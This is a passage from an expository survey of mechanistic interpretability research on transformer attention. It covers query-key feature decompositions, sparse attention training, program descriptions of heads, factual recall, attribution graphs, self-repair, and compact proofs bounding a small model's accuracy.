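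They first tested the method on single heads trained to select one of 16 items by two known properties. The method found the right number of dimensions when the head had enough room for both properties. Swapping the corresponding parts of two keys moved all the attention from the original item to the other one. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method gave wrong counts.

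One study examined heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of the five categories tested, including fruits and vehicles, occupied a single dimension. On 1,000 test prompts, exchanging the components of the key vectors in these five dimensions shifted far more attention to an item from the wrong category than exchanging five random dimensions did. But some attention did not move, so the heads also use features that the method did not find.

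A second experiment used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of them. A head can find the box by the object's name or by its place in the order. The order part took up two or three dimensions and the name part usually nine or ten. Exchanging both parts moved most of the attention. Since a score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split each score into an order part, a name part and a remainder. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, which is easy to miss in the attention pattern.

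Lee and colleagues found similar effects in Qwen 3 4B Instruct. Their method needs no extra training, but a researcher must know which features to test for, and the model may not divide information into those features.

### Finding the pairs in the weights

A researcher who does not want to choose the features in advance can decompose the query-key matrix itself. Its singular value decomposition turns the score into

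$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(z_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot z_j)$$

For a head in GPT-2 small, this sum has at most 64 terms. These terms help explain the head's attention only if the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ correspond to features. There is no obvious reason why they should, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another and features need not be.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when this alignment occurs. They trained a small model to store features in fewer dimensions than there were features, while an attention head learned to respond to particular pairs. With 20 features in ten dimensions and one relevant pair, the head's strongest singular vectors lined up with that pair, and the other features became perpendicular to it. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, all 20 pairs lined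 up with singular vectors.

Franco and colleagues also proved a result for a single relevant pair, with feature $x$ on the query side. After training, the matrix has one term, whose query direction is

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x$$

where $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$ and the columns of $X$ are all the query-side features. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity and $u$ points exactly along $x$. Real features are less even. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features almost as uneven as the most uneven layer they had measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75 (a value of 1 means the same direction).

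The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, a few terms should explain why one key scores above the average of the others. The team examined heads in Pythia-160M that help with indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John". Typically, one to four terms were enough to account for the difference in score, and the number fell during training.

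This count can make an explanation look simpler than it is, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and negative terms may cancel large positive ones. If the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 1 and a single term reaches it, although all four matter. A separate measure of how unevenly the contributions are distributed avoids this problem and also showed increasing concentration during training. The concentration disappeared when Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values the same, so it does not come from a few large singular values. But these results cover only heads already known to matter for one task, and some of those heads showed much less concentration.

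Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the query and key matrices separately into pieces that can each span all the heads in a layer. Each piece detects one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction into the queries or keys. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original matrix. Training favours pieces that the model needs on few inputs. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is weakened or removed, including combinations an adversary chooses to do the most damage.

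If query piece $c$ detects $v_c$ and writes $u_c$, and key piece $d$ detects $v'_d$ and writes $u'_d$, the score is, apart from the remainder,

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{c,d} (v_c \cdot z_i)\,(u_c^\top R_{i-j}\, u'_d)\,(v'_d \cdot z_j)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two features respond to the current text. The middle factor comes from the weights and measures how strongly the features interact. It contains a rotation $R_{i-j}$ because this model, like many newer ones, encodes position by rotating queries and keys. The same pair of features can therefore raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. For two matching directions that turn by 0.5 radians per position, the interaction is 1 at distance 0 and −0.99 at distance 6.

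Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The second layer had 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, which makes 720 pairs for its six heads. One pair was active on nearly every token and interacted most strongly at short distances. Removing its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, whereas removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

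Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". The query piece responds to most such verbs, but usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or a similar word comes before the verb. As the explanation predicts, a verb late in a text often mistakenly attends to an "it" in an unrelated earlier sentence, because the pair checks for the two words and not for a grammatical link between them.

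The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping only the pieces that the method marks as needed raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. When an adversary optimised which unneeded pieces to weaken, the output distribution changed by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but a change this large means that some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces matter a great deal.

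### Training a model to attend to fewer tokens

Instead of searching for structure in a finished model, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training the model so that it has less attention to explain. They add a gate $A_{ij}$ to each connection between a query position and a key position. The gate is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-q_i \cdot k_j})$ and 0 otherwise, and it multiplies the attention weight after the softmax. Training then solves

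$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the usual next-token loss and $\tau$ is a limit on that loss. A multiplier on the loss rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it does better, so the pressure towards fewer connections adjusts itself.

| Model | Sequence length | Connections left | Loss before | Target loss |
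|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, which correspond to a rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. In GPT-2, an average head keeps fewer than ten connections for a whole 64-token sequence. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single GPU.

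In a small model that adds two-digit numbers, ordinary attention spreads information about each digit across all positions. With the penalty on connections, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer only to the digits it depends on, and in the second layer to the carry if there is one.

Draye and colleagues also gave GPT-2 a string of letters followed by an incomplete copy, a task for induction heads. Explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original and 9 in the sparse version, and those 9 had cleaner induction patterns. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. This reduction makes it much faster to trace attention inside attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another.

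An explanation of the sparse model does not necessarily explain the original. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40% to 50%. The individual connections overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they aim to reorganise the computation.

### Describing heads with programs

A program that predicts a head's attention pattern from the text describes the head more compactly than a list of feature pairs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write such programs for every head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama 3B. They recorded each head's patterns on short children's stories, kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and put a summary into a prompt. The language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, returned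 a Python function that takes a sentence and outputs an attention pattern. It could use tools for identifying grammatical relations. They then gave the model the cases where the function did best and worst, and it revised the function once. Producing the programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

Hayes and colleagues score a predicted pattern $\hat A$ on new stories by its overlap with the true pattern:

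$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.54. For GPT-2, programs had an average overlap of 0.46 with the heads they were written for. Choosing the best program in the whole collection for each head raised the average to 0.61, and for 96% of the heads the best program was one written for a different head. For TinyLlama, the average rose from 0.28 to 0.67. These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives higher averages for the best programs, 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.74 for TinyLlama, and does not explain the difference. It also gives an average of 0.79 for Llama 3B. The programs fit BERT, which has no causal mask, much less well.

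Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads' attention patterns in the running model with patterns computed by programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. The heads kept their own value and output matrices. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the stories rose by as little as 16%. When the programs came from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of the heads had been replaced. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing up to 30% or 40% of the heads did not significantly lower accuracy. Such replacements could also make a model easier to verify.

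The comparison with simply removing the same heads weakens this result. On the benchmarks, removing heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been removed. Much of the accuracy was therefore preserved because these tests do not need those heads. On perplexity, a more sensitive measure, replacing heads with programs worked better than removing them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama 3B, but in TinyLlama only once about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

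Even a program that accurately describes a head's behaviour does not reveal which features in the query and key produce the score, because the program works from the words and their grammar while the head works from vectors.

### Mixed roles, shared work and idle attention

Assigning one program or one label to each head assumes a head does one thing. The strongest previous-token head in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. It also attends to punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece but a different key piece.

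Conversely, several heads in that layer attend to recent tokens because of the same pair of query and key pieces, and none of the layer's query and key pieces belongs to a single head. The heads seem to read partly different information from those tokens, although Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. Analyzing one head at a time, as the singular-vector method does, can describe each head's contribution but will not show that the contributions belong together.

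Rotary position encoding complicates this further because it makes the query-key matrix different for each distance between two tokens. Franco and colleagues found that singular vectors can still line up with features in a toy model with rotary encoding, which Pythia also uses. They leave open what happens when a head responds to more features than it has dimensions. In their preliminary tests, the least important features shared a pair of singular vectors, so a single term could represent several features.

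Many heads also put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. A head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend somewhere, and BERT's heads use the separator token for this. Programs reproduce this behaviour easily, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that many of the best-fitting heads behave this way. A program that always chooses the first token can score well on such a head and still miss the rare inputs on which the head attends elsewhere.

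The gates that Draye and colleagues add give a head the option of closing all its connections and writing nothing. In ordinary GPT-2, attention to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, this attention drops sharply after the third layer and is close to zero from the sixth layer on.

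## How is the joint work of attention and feed-forward layers explained?

An explanation of one head's attention pattern leaves out the feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of the weights in a typical block. In the usual account, attention moves information between positions, and feed-forward layers process it at each position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar division of labor but describes attention as both moving and processing information.

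The two kinds of layer also have something in common. Leaving out bias terms, a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = \sum_n \phi(r_n \cdot z)\, w_n$$

Neuron $n$ compares the vector $z$ with its input weights $r_n$, applies the nonlinear function $\phi$, and outputs its weights $w_n$ scaled by the result. The input weights act like a key and the output weights like a value. A head computes its keys and values from the current text, whereas a neuron's are fixed after training, so a feed-forward layer can supply information that the text doesn't contain. Recalling a fact requires such information, so it is a good test of the proposed division of work between attention and feed-forward layers.

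### How GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used a GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). For each model they chose about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

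The first experiment used attention knockout to find out when information reaches the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

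Geva and colleagues next examined the vector at the subject's last token. They applied the model's final linear map to this vector, as if it came from the last layer, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's original token vectors, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

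To find out which layers add this information, they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. In GPT-2, removing early feed-forward outputs cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This fits the usual view that feed-forward layers add stored facts and attention layers move information between tokens.

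The model still has to select one attribute from many. For each layer of GPT-2, Geva and colleagues checked whether the attention output at the last position promoted the model's eventual answer more than any other token. It did so in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 44.4% when it could attend only to itself and the subject's last token.

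Attention did more here than copy the top entry from the subject's vector, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector but first in the attention output. The selection also depends on the earlier feed-forward layers, since giving the upper attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers reduced successful selections by up to half.

The attention heads themselves store some of the knowledge. Multiplying a head's output-value matrix by the token vectors on both sides gives a table of which tokens the head promotes when it reads a given token. In 30.2% of the successful selections in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's table had the answer among the top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2, these associations were spread over 150 heads. The division of labour therefore describes the early steps well, but it fails for the final step, in which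 heads transform the information as they move it.

These experiments are limited because reading intermediate vectors as lists of tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers, and because a knockout misses information that moved before the blocked layers. Finding where a model processes a fact also does not show where to edit it. Geva and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, who could change a fact by editing weights outside the places where localisation methods suggested the model stored it.

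### Do other models recall facts the same way?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, each on 100 facts that it recalled correctly. They added noise to the subject's token vectors, then measured how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored one component's original output. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early feed-forward layers had the largest effects. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects.

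Choe and colleagues got a different result from a second test, in which they restored the full vector at a layer but kept one component corrupted. The table shows how much this reduced recovery for the attention and feed-forward layers where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention corrupted | Feed-forward corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
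| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

In a third test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted related words among the model's top 50 predictions. Removing early attention now had a substantial effect in the Qwen models. They consider this test more reliable for attention because information can take other routes when only one layer is corrupted. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

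That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The third test differs from the second in the number of layers, the replacement value and the outcome it measures, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Early attention might also matter because it gathers the pieces of a name that spans several tokens, without storing any facts about it. The pattern is not consistent within families either, since LLaMA 3.2 3B relied on early attention in the third test but not in the first. The results do show that the account from GPT-2 and GPT-J does not apply unchanged to every model.

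### Heads that activate particular neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied the interaction between individual attention heads and individual neurons. They looked for next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the vector of a particular token, so that activating the neuron raises that token's logit. In GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, they took the 40 best-matching neurons from each of the last five layers.

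For each neuron, they searched 10,000 texts for the 20 that activated it most. They then measured each earlier head's direct contribution as the dot product $h \cdot r_n$ of the head's output and the neuron's input weights. A head counted as active on a text if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

Some heads contributed only in certain contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" had one head for rankings ("debuted at number one") and another for identification numbers ("passport number"). The heads seem to detect the context, while the neuron supplies a word that may not have appeared earlier in the text.

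To test such descriptions at scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write one for each head from the active and inactive texts, then use it to predict the head's activity on ten new texts. They scored the predictions by averaging the accuracy on active and inactive texts, so guessing would give about 0.5. The mean score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, little better than guessing, though some heads scored much higher. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that responded to repeated phrases, as induction heads do.

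Ablation supported the link between heads and neurons. Setting a head's output to zero lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head was active than on others. The difference was statistically clear in three sizes of GPT-2, but the drop in probability was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may do the same work or take over after ablation.

### Feed-forward layers can change the effective attention map

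A feed-forward layer acts on one position at a time, but it can change how much each token influences the result. After attention, the vector at a position is a sum of contributions from several tokens, and a nonlinear function can suppress some of these contributions more than others.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured this effect by extending their earlier method, which uses the lengths of token contributions instead of attention weights. To divide a neuron's output among the tokens, they used integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual input. If token $j$ contributes $x_j$ to a neuron's input and the total $S$ is not zero, its share of the output works out as

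$$x_j\, \frac{\phi(S)}{S}$$

For example, suppose token A contributes $(-4, 1)$ to the inputs of two ReLU neurons and token B contributes $(1, 2)$. The totals are −3 and 3, so the first neuron outputs zero and the second passes its input on. Before the ReLU, A's contribution is longer than B's (4.12 compared with 2.24). Afterwards, A's contribution has length 1 and B's has length 2, so B becomes the more influential token.

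Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to 11 BERT-type models and two small text generators, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured how much each step changed the contribution maps as one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it, so zero means no change in ranking. Feed-forward networks changed the maps by an average of 0.21 across layers in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. These networks often strengthened links between pieces of one word or between words in a fixed expression. How often two tokens occur together did not explain this, as the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.14.

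Later steps undo much of the feed-forward layer's change. The residual connection adds back the layer's input vector, which in most layers is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. Layer normalisation then shrinks a few entries in which the feed-forward output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries that normalisation scales down most, the average feed-forward effect dropped to 0.09 in BERT and almost to zero (0.02) in GPT-2.

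They interpret this as possible redundancy. But a map based on length can hide an important change, because a short contribution may lie in the direction that a later head or neuron is sensitive to. The analysis does not test whether the cancelled changes affect predictions.

### Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed

An attribution graph combines many such interactions into a map of how a model reached one output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build these graphs from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers. The transcoder is a separately trained network with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and later ones. They tested the method on an 18-layer language model, and Neuronpedia later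 published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

To connect the features, the method runs the model on a prompt and records its attention patterns and normalisation factors. It then holds these fixed. Every head now adds up its values with constant weights, so the path from one feature to the next is linear. Draye and colleagues write the strength of a connection as

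$$a = f^\top J\, g$$

where $f$ is what the first feature writes, $g$ is what the second feature reads, and $J$ is the linear map between them, which includes every route through the heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) explains the advantage: for a given input, the output-value circuits and transcoders form an exactly linear graph, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to analyse it.

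However, the graph leaves out what determines the attention pattern. Suppose that, in the earlier two-key example, a feature raises the first key's score from 0 to 2 but does not affect the values. Because the pattern is fixed, the graph attributes none of the head's output of 0.762 to this feature. In the real model, removing the feature would make the scores equal and reduce the output to zero. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier feature circuits, which treat attention as a constant.

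The transcoder also only approximates the feed-forward layers. Bushnaq and colleagues object that its features have a different mathematical form from the original network, which makes it hard to relate them to the actual weights or to predict behaviour on other kinds of text.

### Adding the reasons for attention

Kamath and colleagues fill the gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to the attribution graph. The attention score is a sum over pairs of query-side and key-side features, as in the decompositions described earlier. The analysis must find which heads carry a connection and which features make those heads attend where they do.

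The prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" illustrates both steps. Draye and colleagues analysed it in a version of GPT-2 they had trained to use few attention connections, and report that their findings agree with the "opposite of" case of Kamath and colleagues. The ordinary graph connects a group of features for "large" directly to the logit for "small", but it does not show why the last position reads from "large".

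To find the heads responsible, Draye and colleagues removed one attention component's contribution, recomputed the connection, and subtracted the result from the total. Five heads in late layers, all reading from the position of "large" and writing to the last position, carried 80% of the connection. The researchers then traced which features influenced these heads' queries and keys. The queries depended mainly on features for words in quotation marks, while the keys depended on features for both "large" and "opposite". So "opposite" helps direct attention to the word whose opposite the model must give, which a graph with fixed attention patterns would not show.

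In ordinary GPT-2, the same analysis needed more than forty heads to reach 80%. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of a connection took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version. Computing these attributions took minutes per graph instead of hours. Sparsity makes the explanation easier to read, but the clearest example therefore comes from a retrained model.

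Work in 2026 has extended these methods. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying how a head behaves across a large body of text, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid transcoders by using one method to decompose the weights of both attention and feed-forward layers, which lets them draw graphs between pieces of the model's own weights. In their comparison, these pieces gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders did. They also used the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

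### Training with mostly zero weights

Another way to get small circuits is to limit the connections during training. Draye's team removes connections between positions, but every neuron and head still reads from the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of the weights in both attention and feed-forward layers to be zero. A feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 small reads all 768 entries of its input. If a neuron has only a handful of nonzero input weights, a person can list every entry it depends on.

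One of their circuits uses both kinds of layer to close a quotation in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. One early feed-forward neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, to copy the type to the end of the string.

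For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also report preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones, without which a circuit in a sparse model explains only that model.

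### Self-repair and causal claims

Explanations of ordinary models also have to account for self-repair, in which later layers make up for a component that the experimenter has removed. Suppose a head adds 2 to the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. When the experimenter ablates it, a previously inactive backup head adds 1.4. The margin falls by only 0.6, so the first head looks much less important than it was in the original run.

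Layer normalisation can have a similar effect without any backup head. Suppose a vector's component in the answer's direction is 4, of which one head supplied 1, and normalisation divides it by 2. Removing the head leaves 3. If the divisor stayed at 2, the normalised value would fall from 2 to 1.5. But removing the head may also reduce the vector's spread, and therefore the divisor. If the divisor falls to 1.8, the normalised value is 1.67, so the drop is a third smaller than expected.

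An experimenter can prevent this by holding all later components at their original outputs. In the backup example, the measured effect is then 2, the head's direct contribution. If the later layers are allowed to react, the effect is 0.6, which is how much the model depends on the head. Both numbers are correct, but a paper that reports only the second cannot conclude that the model hardly used the head, and a developer cannot use the first to predict the effect of deleting the head.

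Kadem and Zheng attribute the problem to an assumption behind many faithfulness tests that removing a component has the same effect regardless of which other components are present. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, while removing both severely harms performance. Testing groups of heads can reveal this, but even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

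The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues offers a partial answer, because it requires the output to stay the same when any combination of pieces marked as unneeded is removed. Removing both a piece and its only backup would change the output, so to the extent that training enforces this requirement, at least one of them must be marked as needed.

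## Can an explanation of attention shorten a proof about the model?

The robustness certificates described earlier cover small regions around individual inputs. Another useful guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy over a whole input distribution. Running the model on every input would give its exact accuracy, but there are usually too many inputs. An explanation can reduce the work by showing that one case is the worst of a large group, so that checking it covers the rest.

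Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any model of the right type, outputs a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measure the proof's length by the program's running time.

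A good proof takes little compute to check and gives a bound close to the model's true accuracy. A program that always outputs zero is sound and takes almost no compute, but its bound is vacuous. A wrong explanation cannot make a proof unsound, because the program checks the explanation against the weights, but it usually leads to a weak bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, with the bound reflecting the explanation's accuracy and the compute reflecting its simplicity.

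### A model that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained transformers with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layer to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 models from different random starting points. Each model saw less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences during training, and their average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

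The vocabulary has only 64 tokens, so the QK and OV circuits fit into 64-by-64 tables. In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the query token. It rises by an average of 1.236 when the key token goes up by one, so each number gets about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times the weight of the number below it. The QK table's largest singular value is about 620 times its second largest.

The OV table shows that the head copies the number it attends to, whose logit ends up an average of 21.7 above the others. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 sequences have a maximum of 6 or less. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. The head therefore finds the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying what it attends to.

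### From every sequence to three distinct numbers

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. The next proof uses the separation into circuits to check far fewer cases. Fix the last number in the sequence, which supplies the query, and pick a wrong answer. Let $c_j$ be the amount by which the right answer's logit would exceed the wrong one's if position $j$ had all the attention weight. The model prefers the right answer exactly when

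$$\sum_j e^{s_j} c_j > 0$$

If we ignore the effect of position, each term in the sum depends only on the number at its own position. We can then replace all the numbers except the maximum and the last one with copies of whichever of those numbers has the smallest term. This cannot increase the sum, and the new sequence contains at most three distinct numbers. If the model answers every such simplified sequence correctly, it also answers the original correctly.

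There are about 180,000 combinations of maximum, last number, third number and number of copies. The proof allows for position by assuming the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues estimate that the proof takes about $2^{25}$ floating-point operations, about four million times fewer than the $2^{47}$ needed for brute force. The guaranteed accuracy falls from 99.92% to an average of 95.3%.

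The saving in compute is larger for longer inputs. For models trained on 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The same proof strategy took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

### Many copies of 62 and one 63

The softmax divides attention among all the keys in a sequence. If a sequence contains one 63 and many copies of 62, each 62 gets less weight than the 63, but together they can get more. So even though 63 gets more attention than any other number, and the head copies what it attends to, comparing the keys one at a time doesn't prove that the model answers 63 whenever the sequence contains it.

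The table applies the average figures from the four-number models to longer sequences. It assumes that copying either number puts its logit 21.7 above the other's.

| Copies of 62 | Weight on 63 | Total weight on 62 | Logit of 63 minus logit of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 0.534 | 0.466 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.462 | 0.538 | −1.6 |
| 19 | 0.153 | 0.847 | −15.0 |

A model with four inputs does not have this problem because it can receive at most three copies of 62. With 20 inputs, a head with the same scores would give the wrong answer if 62 appeared four or more times. A sound proof therefore has to account for how often the third number occurs, as the proof with simplified sequences does.

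Such sequences are rare under the training distribution. Among random sequences of 20 numbers, about 1 in 21,000 contains exactly one 63 and at least four copies of 62. A model can therefore have high accuracy and still fail on inputs that an attacker could easily construct.

A proof about accuracy can make use of this rarity. Let $X_j = -e^{s_j}c_j$ be the amount by which position $j$ favours the wrong answer. If the numbers are independent, a Chernoff bound limits the probability of an error for any $\lambda > 0$:

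$$P\Big(\sum_j X_j > 0\Big) \le \prod_j \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_j}\big]$$

Computing the right side of the Chernoff bound takes one average per position, regardless of the number of sequences. Adding the bounds for all the wrong answers gives an upper bound on the total error rate. For example, if one of 20 integers is 63 and the other 19 are independent and uniform from 0 to 62, the best Chernoff bound on the probability of at least four copies of 62 is 0.088%, while the true probability is 0.020%. The bound is still proven, because the input distribution is known exactly.

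### Cheaper proofs give weaker bounds

To reduce the computation further, Gross and colleagues stopped checking each third number separately. Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the proof groups all numbers at least a chosen gap below it and assumes the worst copying behaviour in the group. If a sequence contains a number closer to the maximum than this gap, the proof counts the model's answer as wrong. With a gap of 5 for every maximum, this rule alone would count the model's answers as wrong on about 23% of all sequences.

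A second technique reduces the error from bounding two quantities separately. Suppose one part of a margin is $10y$ and another is $-10y + z$, with $y$ either 0 or 1 and $z$ between −1 and 1. The sum is never below −1, but adding the separate minimums gives −11. Moving the second part's average over $z$, which is $-10y$, into the first part gives the exact bound of −1. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy of the proof that needs less computation falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

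The table gives averages over the 151 four-number models. In it, $v$ is the vocabulary size, $K$ is the number of inputs, and $d$ is the width of the model.

| Proof | Cost grows like | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | $v^3K^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Third numbers grouped | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
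| Grouped, low-rank QK table | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Grouped, cheapest treatment of the QK table | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The last two proofs avoid computing the whole QK table by using the fact that one term dominates it. They save little computation overall because the OV table still takes $v^2d$ operations. Gross and colleagues could describe the copying in words but found no way to bound it with less computation.

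Among models verified with the same type of proof, bounds tended to be tighter when one term dominated the model's QK table more strongly. This suggests that a more faithful explanation gives a better bound for a proof of the same length. Across different types of proof, however, those that relied more on the explanation gave weaker bounds, because each simplification discards some detail of the model and the bound has to allow for the worst case of whatever was discarded.

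### Small errors without known structure

The QK table is a product of four matrices: the token embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its main component. The remainders were small and had no visible pattern, and their actual effect on the product was small. But their worst-case combined effect was orders of magnitude larger, which made the bound on accuracy trivial.

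If 1,024 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.32, because it grows with the square root of the number of errors. A proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a total of 10.24, which is 32 times as large. If each of three successive steps loosened the bound by the same factor, the final bound could be over 30,000 times too large.

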